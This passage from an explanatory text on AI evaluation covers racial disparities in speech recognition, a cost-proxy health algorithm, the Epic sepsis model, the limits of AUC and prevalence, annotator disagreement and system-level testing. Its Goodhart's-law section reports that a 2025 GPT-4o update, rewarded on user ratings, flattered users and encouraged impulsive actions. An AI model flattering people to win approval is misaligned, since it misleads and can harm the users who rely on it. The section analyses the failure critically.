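Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause, and their evidence points to the acoustic model, the part of a speech recogniser of that period that linked sounds to words. In 206 matched pairs of short phrases, a Black speaker and a white speaker had said exactly the same words, yet the programs still made about twice as many errors for the Black speakers. The companies had probably trained their acoustic models on too few recordings of Black speakers. Vocabulary was not the problem, because the programs' vocabularies included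 98% to 99% of the words that either group used. Grammar was not the problem either, as far as the researchers could tell. The companies kept secret their language models, which estimate which words are likely to follow one another, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better on average, even though they gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor".

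The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain part of the gap. But errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a snippet. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. The usual scores did not show results by group. Koenecke and colleagues proposed that companies collect more varied speech and regularly publish these results.

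The snippets were also easier to transcribe than much everyday speech, because the researchers removed interruptions and overlapping voices. *Decoding disparities*, from December 2024, tested four newer recognisers on Black and white patients talking with nurses during home visits. Overall, Amazon's general recogniser did best, with a mean word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. OpenAI's Whisper had a median of 84%. On utterances of fewer than five words, Amazon's error rate was 86%, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker even when it recognised them correctly. The 2020 audit had no such errors to count, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether recognisers improved in between. The figures suggest that a test on clean, single-voice recordings is a poor guide to performance on a conversation between a nurse and a patient.

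### A health programme that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that predicted its target well but, unlike the face and speech programs, had been given the wrong target. US hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

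The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. If the score measures need equally well for both groups, patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, whatever their race:

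E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome that matters, and E is the average. The equation did not hold when Y was the number of chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

The developers had trained the program to predict what a patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. People who have trouble getting care run up smaller bills for the same illness, so the program ranked them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

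UnitedHealth Group, whose company Optum sold the program, replied that the researchers had confirmed that "the cost model was highly predictive of cost", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The model did predict cost well, so a test of its predictive accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Testing it on a larger or more varied set of patients would not have helped, because the evaluation needed to check the model's predictions against something other than cost.

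According to another report in the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the conclusion "misleading", arguing that the score was only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. This objection is fair for the patients whom the hospital referred to their doctors, but weaker for those above the 97th percentile, whom the hospital identified automatically from the score.

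New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth demanding that it either show that its program, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or stop using it, Fox 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Obermeyer worked with the developer without pay to find better prediction targets than cost, and repeating the analysis with those targets reduced the bias by 84%. That figure comes from recalculated scores and does not show how many more Black patients later received help.

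### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. One of the most common programs comes from Epic Systems, which also supplies the hospitals' electronic records. Epic built and tested the first version on 405,000 patient encounters.

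In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of that version on their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the program missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, or roughly 6,900. Of those, 843 involved sepsis, so about one flagged patient in eight had the condition. The ROC AUC was 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure.

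In Jercich's report, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the program. It added that the program would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit if staff could cope with the alerts. But the threshold does not explain the AUC, which is calculated without one, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms at the expense of missing even more sepsis cases.

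Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Epic's evaluation also lacked outside data. The first version of the program used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the program could raise its score by following the doctor. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research on more than 800,000 patient encounters, which found that the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients.

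Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that Epic trained this version on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and used a different type of model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The studies use different thresholds and different definitions of sepsis, so the table's rows are only roughly comparable, except those comparing the two versions at the same four health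 systems.

| Version and test | ROC AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | about 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Version 2, the same four systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Version 2, Boston area, 2024, one score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Version 2, Boston area, 2024, every prediction | 0.62 | 4% |

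The second version outscored the first on every metric at all four health systems. In this case, Epic's internal figures, between 0.83 and 0.86, were consistent with what Wong and colleagues measured. Most alerts are still false, partly because sepsis is rare. At one of the four systems, 30% of the sepsis cases developed in the first hour before a blood count was available, too early for the program to give a reliable score. The threshold that caught 60% of the cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Epic was right to say in 2021 that each hospital has to tune the program.

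Tuttle and colleagues show that the sepsis program's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers summarise its scores. The program produces a new prediction every 15 minutes. The usual per-patient analysis takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis begins or, for patients who never develop it, the highest score of the whole stay. This ignores false alerts from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for false alerts. When the researchers asked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from six to 24 for every true one. If staff muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals allow, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. This was probably because muting after an early false alert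 blocked a later correct one.

The Boston hospitals ran the program without retraining it on their own patients. The four systems in the other study did retrain it, and their AUC for individual predictions 12 hours ahead was between 0.75 and 0.85. The lack of retraining therefore probably explains some of the poor Boston result, along with the different method of calculation.

Neither study found a clear disadvantage for any racial group, but in Boston the program performed much worse for older patients. The per-patient AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The program flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Neither study measured the second version's effect on deaths, so whether it saves lives is still unknown.

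According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The old figures therefore remain relevant, but they no longer describe every hospital that uses the product. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) still cites the 67% miss rate for "the widely deployed Epic Sepsis model" without giving the version.

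### Audits by users, and audits of what errors do to them

Users run into failures that professional auditors didn't think to test for. In a user-led audit, the people who use a system look for its failures themselves. Commenters who suspect that the newspaper's filter blocks their dialect could post the same remark in two spellings, note which version appears, and pool their results. They don't need access to the model, and they know which errors matter to them. However, people report failures more readily than successes, so a hundred complaints can establish that a problem exists but not how common it is. Measuring that requires testing the suspected failure on a representative set of cases.

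Other audits examine how errors affect users. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) studied how African American users react when speech recognition misunderstands them. The errors left people feeling "othered", or treated as outsiders. Mengesha had also worked on the 2020 speech audit, but this time the authors included staff of Google Research, part of a company that makes such systems. Word error rate counts a misheard name and a misheard "the" equally, and it doesn't measure whether someone felt excluded or gave up on the device.

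### What auditors cannot see

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their photographs to the programming interfaces that let other companies' software use a model, so a finished consumer product may behave differently. They counted wrong labels but could not see what customers did with them. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", with no confidence score, so the auditors could not check whether another threshold would have treated the groups more equally. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause of the bias they found because they had the program's inputs, its scores and records of the patients' later health. They point out that outsiders usually get none of this, because companies keep such programs secret.

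Auditors' own cases can also be unrepresentative. Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of members of parliament, taken in good light, and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. The 2021 sepsis study covered one hospital. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no finite dataset can represent a general ability such as "visual understanding". The same objection applies to an auditor who generalises from one set of faces to every use of face analysis.

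Comparing error rates between groups does not show whether a system predicts the right thing either. An auditor who had checked only whether the health program predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients might have approved it. Tech Policy Press's *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* argues from the same case that a system can perform consistently across groups and still be designed to predict the wrong thing.

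These problems persist even when the law requires audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but many of the published audits lack demographic data for some applicants and use metrics that do not match how employers use the tools. Most of the audits report no apparent breach of the four-fifths rule, a common test for hiring discrimination that compares groups' selection rates. After accounting for the missing data, many of the same tools could be in breach.

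## Why can a single metric mislead?

An overall error rate can hide a group of people for whom a system works badly. Systems with the same score can also behave very differently. A system can even keep its score but become far less useful if people use it where the cases it looks for are rarer.

### The same program in two populations

Suppose a program screens people for a disease. Its sensitivity, the medical name for recall, is 90%, so it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, so it clears 90 of every 100 people who don't. One hospital uses it on 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, half of whom have the disease. Another uses it to screen 1,000 members of the public, 1% of whom have the disease.

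| | Clinic (500 ill) | Public (10 ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The program is equally accurate in both places, but among the public about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. Healthy people outnumber ill people there by 99 to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. If π is the prevalence, the share of people who are ill, then:

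precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The same arithmetic helps explain why most alerts from the second Epic sepsis model are false although its AUC is high.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers often deliberately train medical models on a more even mix of ill and healthy people than hospitals see. A hospital that knows how common the illness is among its patients can correct for this with Bayes' rule. For example, if a model is accurate for a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, it might correctly give a patient there a 90% chance of being ill, or odds of 9 to 1. Among the public, where 1% of people are ill, the odds before the test are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same result gives odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. The correction works only if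 the model's input data for ill people is similar in both groups, which it may not be, since patients at a specialist clinic are likely to have more advanced disease.

### What ROC AUC leaves out

ROC AUC can mislead even though it does not depend on prevalence, because it uses only the order of the scores, and a hospital or newspaper needs more information than that.

The five comments in the first section's example scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, with an AUC of 0.83. If the developers divide every score by ten, the order stays the same and so does the AUC. But a newspaper that blocks everything above 0.5 would go from blocking three comments to blocking none.

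Dividing the scores by ten also ruins their calibration. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, a fifth fall ill. Flores and colleagues explain that AUC shows how well a model would do if somebody first calibrated it perfectly, which may be much better than it does with its actual scores. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

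The AUC also contains no information about the cost of each kind of error, which determines where the threshold should be. With a calibrated model, the best policy is to act when the risk exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an ill person is four times as harmful as treating a healthy one, people should be treated when their chance of being ill is above 20%. A flagged patient in the clinic has a 90% chance of being ill and should be treated, while a flagged member of the public has an 8% chance and should not be treated on this evidence alone. Flores and colleagues propose a score that weights each error by its harm and averages the results over the range of prevalences an evaluator considers plausible. The score is still a single number, but calculating it requires the evaluator to state the harms and the range.

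AUC can miss an improvement in a model's scores. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recalibrated the scores of a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The AUC hardly changed, but the model's "rater equivalence" rose from 4.24 people to 7.63. Rater equivalence is the number of people whose combined judgements would predict another person's judgement as well as the model does. The margins of error are wide, and the gain matters only to someone who uses the scores as probabilities. A site that just wants the hundred most suspicious comments for its moderators needs only a good ranking, and AUC is a reasonable metric for that.

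### Which mistakes people notice

All these metrics count every false alarm equally, but users don't. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, asked 225 people to check whether a program had correctly sorted sentences into descriptions of laptops and jackets. The researchers invented the program's answers so they could control its mistakes. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy for a person to classify, while "I am going to buy a new cheap one" is impossible.

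Three versions of the program each made eight mistakes on the same 30 sentences, so all three were 73% accurate. On average, participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the mistakes fell on easy sentences, 73% when they fell on difficult ones, and 78% when they fell on impossible ones. They estimated that a version with no mistakes was 82% accurate on the mixed sentences and 95% accurate on a set of easy ones.

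People forgave the mistakes on impossible sentences partly because they could not recognise them. The version that got eight of the ten sentences wrong gave answers to them that participants still agreed with 67% of the time. Several participants said they sided with the program when in doubt.

The kind of error matters too. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Kocielnik and others with a program that finds meeting requests in emails. Users thought the program was more accurate when its designers had tuned it to miss few requests than when they had tuned it to raise few false alarms. Other researchers had argued that users generally mind false alarms more than misses. Which error users mind more probably depends on how much trouble each one causes, and an unwanted calendar entry is easy to delete.

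Only 45 people saw each version of the laptop-and-jacket program, and they had to judge every answer, which users of a comment filter never do. Perceived accuracy would also be a poor replacement for accuracy, because developers could raise it by moving a system's mistakes to cases that users can't check. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that optimising for it could manipulate people into trusting a system too much.

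### Majority votes and contested labels

The laptop and jacket sentences had right answers because the people who wrote them had a particular product in mind. Nobody can look up whether a comment is toxic, so developers usually ask several people, called annotators, and take the majority's answer as the "true" label. A comment that six of ten annotators call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten call toxic, and the data no longer includes the disagreement of the other four.

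Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, collected evidence that such disputes are common. In one set of 24,000 tweets, a majority of annotators labeled 5% as hate speech, but all of them agreed on that label for only 1.3%. Moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with one another about 29% of the posts they removed. In another study, giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

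Some disagreement among annotators is noise, because people misread comments or click the wrong button. Gordon and colleagues wanted to remove the noise and keep the real differences of opinion. They define a person's "primary label", or stable opinion, as the label that person would choose most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers. The method estimates how often annotators depart from their own stable opinions, infers those opinions, and scores the model against each person's opinion separately.

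The first step uses cases in which the same annotator unknowingly judged the same item twice. Let r be the share of these cases in which the two answers differ, and p_flip the chance that any one answer departs from the stable opinion. With two possible labels, the answers differ only if exactly one of them is a departure:

r = 2 × p_flip × (1 − p_flip)

Solving for p_flip gives:

p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

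Few people judge any single comment twice, so the researchers pool comments with similar levels of agreement. Among comments with similar splits, such as six annotators answering "toxic" and four "not toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Putting r = 0.291 into the formula gives a p_flip of about 0.176.

The second step removes the noise. A "toxic" vote comes either from someone who thinks the comment toxic and answered accordingly, or from someone who does not and slipped. If q is the share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic", then:

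0.6 = q × (1 − 0.176) + (1 − q) × 0.176

The solution is q = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. Stable opinions therefore split about 65% to 35%, which is somewhat clearer than the 60% to 40% split in the raw votes. For the same example, the paper gives .54 and .28 and treats the remaining 18% as noise. Rescaled to add up to one, its figures are about 66% and 34%, nearly the same result.

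Finally, the researchers draw ten labels for each comment from these estimated opinions and score the model against all ten with any ordinary metric. A model that calls this comment toxic now gets about 65% of the credit instead of all of it.

### Even a perfect model loses a quarter of its score

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an "oracle", an imaginary model that always predicts the majority label. On an ordinary test set, the oracle scores 100% on every metric. The table shows its scores against individual people's raw votes, and then against their estimated stable opinions.

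| Task | Metric | Raw votes | Stable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | .697 | .734 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The Jigsaw data, from a Google unit of that name, contain 1.8 million comments. Even a model that perfectly predicted the majority's view of them would have an AUC of only .73 against individual opinions. The best published model's AUC of .95 therefore makes the problem look closer to solved than it is. Scoring against individual opinions changes the results much less for recognising objects and the meanings of words, because people mostly agree on these, so the usual way of scoring works well for the tasks on which the field developed it.

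The oracle's recall on toxic comments was .494, meaning that just over half of all the stable opinions that a comment is toxic belonged to people whom the majority outvoted. Gordon and colleagues found similar recall in a real model, which they trained using a popular design from Jigsaw's public contest. When they measured it against individual opinions instead of majority labels, its recall fell from .827 to .499 and its AUC fell from .973 to .726.

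The .73 applies only to systems that deliver the majority's verdict on each comment, though the paper presents it as the highest AUC that any model could achieve. Such systems are still the relevant case for a platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up. But AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, and the oracle outputs only yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could have a higher AUC, because it would put a comment that offends 45% of readers above one that offends 2%, while the oracle scores both as harmless. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, because no single verdict can agree with more people than the majority's does.

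### How far to trust the adjusted score

The researchers checked the method on 577 Jigsaw comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, so that each annotator's most frequent answer was a fair guide to their stable opinion. Adjustment brought accuracy 27.4% closer, and AUC 35.5% closer, to the scores based on these answers. The method therefore corrects only about a third of the distortion from noise.

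Its results also depend on how the user estimates p_flip. For the many datasets without repeated judgements, Gordon and colleagues use a technique from film recommendation that predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, and they treat its error rate as p_flip. On Jigsaw, this raised the oracle's AUC from .734 to .806. The news credibility result relies on this technique and on only 50 articles, so it is the least certain row in the table. Gordon and colleagues warn that anyone with a reason to inflate a score could do so by choosing the settings after seeing the data.

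The formulas assume that people slip equally often on all comments with a similar split of votes. When there are more than two labels, they also assume that a slip is equally likely to produce any of the wrong ones. The scoring counts a verdict as wrong whenever it differs from someone's stable opinion, even if that person would have accepted either answer. It also weights all errors and all people equally, so a model can still score best by matching the largest group's opinion.

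Annotators are not users and may come from different groups than the people who will post on the site. The adjusted score predicts what share of annotators would agree with a model's decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues note that the 2021 study did not test this score with users of a real system.

Resnick and colleagues give similar advice but use a simpler method. They advise evaluators to score a model against one person at a time and average the scores, without trying to remove noise. Suppose that 60% of people would call each comment in a set toxic. A model that always answers "toxic" would agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but it would score nearly 100% against the majority vote of a large panel.

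They also say this advice doesn't always apply. A tumour is either there or not, and missing it harms the patient equally whether many or few radiologists would have spotted it. Disagreement among experts is then only error, so evaluators should find out the truth from a biopsy or later records instead of averaging opinions. Resnick and colleagues argue that even if a platform claims its written rules make each comment either permitted or forbidden, it is usually worse to get an obvious case wrong than a borderline one, and scoring against individuals takes that into account.

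### Choosing whose opinion counts

A better metric shows how many people will object to a decision, but not which people the system should satisfy. Gordon said in Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) that a platform will make some people unhappy whatever it does, so it should think about which people those will be.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that requires its operators to choose whose judgments count. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text and the annotator's identity and groups. An operator then specifies the make-up of a jury of 12, for example six men and six women with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system selects 100 juries of annotators who fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury,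 and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It can also calculate the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version of jury learning that used only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling annotators as individuals. The standard model's error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

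The researchers then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that the annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

Jury learning makes the choice of whose judgments count visible, but an operator could still choose badly, for example by picking a racist jury. The simulated jurors never discuss a case, and the system needs personal details that annotators may not want stored. A company could also blame an unpopular decision on "the jury". The study did not deploy the system on a live site, so the 13.6% measures how many decisions changed, not whether users preferred the new ones.

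### Evaluation under disagreement since 2025

Researchers now run contests that treat annotators' disagreement as part of the answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes one with two tasks. In the first, a system predicts how annotators' labels split. Such contests score these predictions with measures like the Manhattan distance, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026). If a system predicts a split of 70% to 30% and the true split is 60% to 40%, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. In the second task, the system predicts which label each annotator chose, as jury learning does. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that large language models can do this effectively from a few of a person's earlier labels, without anyone training a special model.

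Gordon and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that predicting the split perfectly doesn't solve the platform's problem. The platform still has to keep or remove the comment, and 40% of people may dislike the result.

More elaborate models do not always help either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three kinds of model on posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. One learned from majority labels, one from the split of votes, and one from each annotator's labels separately. None recovered the accuracy lost on these posts, although calibration improved, so a model's confidence could at least reflect the uncertainty. Annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people had highlighted largely the same words. They had judged the same evidence differently, and no model can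 resolve that disagreement afterwards.

Treating the majority vote of annotators as the truth is still common. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful posts about US elections, does this with three annotators. It cites a proof that errors fall exponentially as the number of annotators grows, but a label can be an error only if the post has a correct label.

Chatbot evaluation has the same problem. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. When a language model judged the replies on a two-point scale, its agreement with the most common human rating was 0.80 when three or four people had chosen that rating and 0.755 when only two had. The difference is modest, but it means that part of an AI judge's apparent error comes from disagreement among the human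 raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) likewise finds that checking an AI judge against a single "gold" rating can give distorted results when several ratings are defensible.

### Goodhart's law

A metric can stop describing a system fairly once developers try to improve their score on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

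Suppose the newspaper judges its comment filter by how many comments readers report as abusive. Among a handful of ordinary filters, the one with the fewest reports is probably the best. But suppose the developers search through thousands of versions for the lowest number, and one version blocks every disagreement. Readers who enjoyed arguing leave and nobody reports anything, so this filter gets an excellent score. The more versions the developers try, the more likely they are to find one like this, because the most extreme scores tend to come from filters that reduce reports without improving the discussion.

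*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a mathematical account of this process, in which the metric equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme successes, the correlation between metric and goal falls to zero among the top-scoring systems, and further optimisation achieves nothing. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, and pushing the score higher makes the real outcome worse. Nobody can tell from the theory alone which form a particular metric will follow, because that would require measuring the goal itself.

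In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often a sensible proxy for helpfulness, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like replies that agree with them. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

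OpenAI's tests before the launch did not reveal the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured it. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the test's metrics included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used as a reward in training, so the test partly checked whether the model had learned to earn those ratings. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were positive.

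OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the company thought the changes had caused the problem together. The user ratings may therefore have contributed less than the story suggests. Still, the incentive exists wherever a company trains a system on approval, clicks or votes in a public chatbot ranking. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, blames it for overconfidence and cheating as well as flattery. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B test results look good.

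## Why does testing one component fail to predict the whole system?

PeopleLens is a pair of smart glasses that Microsoft developed for children who were born blind. A camera on the glasses films the people nearby, and spatial audio makes each person's name seem to come from where they are, so the child can say hello first.

The glasses use a pose model to find people in the image and a face recogniser to identify them. The pose model was among the best on its benchmarks, and the recogniser had scored above 90% in earlier tests. According to Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance*, together they recognised only 10% of the people in a realistic dataset, in which people were not always facing the camera. No metric computed on the models' old test data would have predicted this result.

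### How errors combine

The glasses can name someone only if the pose model finds the person and the recogniser then identifies the face. If the two models' errors are independent, so that a failure by one tells us nothing about the other, the chance that both succeed is the product of their accuracies:

P(both right) = P(pose model right) × P(recogniser right)

Microsoft doesn't give the pose model's accuracy. If it was 95%, the system should have recognised about 86% of people (0.95 × 0.90). Accuracy falls further as a system chains more components together, so ten components that are each right 95% of the time would all be right only 60% of the time.

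In practice errors often share a cause. A turned head hides the face from the recogniser and may also make the person harder to find. The general formula replaces the recogniser's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the people whom the pose model has found:

P(both right) = P(pose model right) × P(recogniser right, given that the pose model is right)

Suppose a system works only when both of its models do, and each model fails on 20 of 100 people. If the failures are independent, the system succeeds with 64 people. If both models fail on the same 20 people because their heads are turned, it succeeds with 80. Shared causes of failure therefore make a chain of models do better than the product of their success rates suggests, but they make a backup less useful. If a second recogniser takes over whenever the first fails, independent errors would leave four people unrecognised. If both fail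 on the same turned heads, all 20 remain unrecognised.

Neither calculation gives a figure close to 10%. Even if their errors never overlapped, a 95% accurate pose model and a 90% accurate recogniser would together fail on 15 people in 100. At least one of the models must therefore have done far worse on the realistic dataset than in its own test, and the turned heads suggest it was the recogniser. For example, a recogniser that identifies 95% of people who face the camera and 2% of those who don't would score about 90% on a test set where 95% of people face the camera. The same model would score about 11% in a playroom where 10% of people do.

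Microsoft's developers later used ten metrics for the whole system. One of the two most useful measured the time between a person appearing in the image and the child hearing the name. The other counted wrong names that lasted three or more frames in a row, because the system corrected shorter mistakes by itself.

Users could also correct some errors. If the camera was pointing at someone's chest, the glasses gave feedback about where the face was, and the user could look up. But users were very confused when the glasses named people who had already left. The developers therefore concentrated on these false identifications and worried less about missed ones. Developers can't tell from an accuracy score for the recogniser alone which errors the rest of the system will correct.

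### Improving one component can make the system worse

Suppose the newspaper's comment filter scores anything in capital letters 0.2 too high. The developers write a rule that subtracts 0.2 from those scores before the site decides what to block. Later they install a better filter that handles capitals correctly, but forget to remove the rule. Abusive comments in capitals now score 0.2 too low, and some get through. The site blocks less abuse even though the new filter has a better test score.

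Deleting the rule would solve this, and if the later component is a model, developers can retrain it on the new filter's scores. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that retraining is not always enough. It uses the term "self-defeating improvement" only when a later component gets worse even after retraining.

Their experiment used a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. Two cameras side by side photograph a street. A depth model estimates the disparity of each point, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures, and the system converts disparity to distance:

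distance = C / disparity

C is a constant that depends on the cameras. Two other models use the resulting 3D map to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one depth model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. As expected, the second had the lower average disparity error. They then retrained the detectors for each depth model and measured their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The table gives the results for one type of detector.

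| | Depth model trained on distance | Depth model trained on disparity | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Car detection | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Pedestrian detection within 20 metres | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| The same, after training only on nearby pedestrians | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |

Wu and colleagues divide a detector's avoidable error into three parts:

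avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that even an ideal detector would make because of flaws in the depth map. Approximation error occurs when the chosen type of detector can't make full use of the map, and estimation error occurs because the detector learns from a limited number of examples.

Errors in estimating disparity probably made car detection worse. If a disparity of 40 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, then 8 pixels means 50 metres. An error of one pixel moves the nearer object by about 25 centimetres but can move the farther one by 7 metres. Average disparity error counts both mistakes equally, although the second could put a car in the wrong place. The model trained on disparity was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, and most cars were fairly far away.

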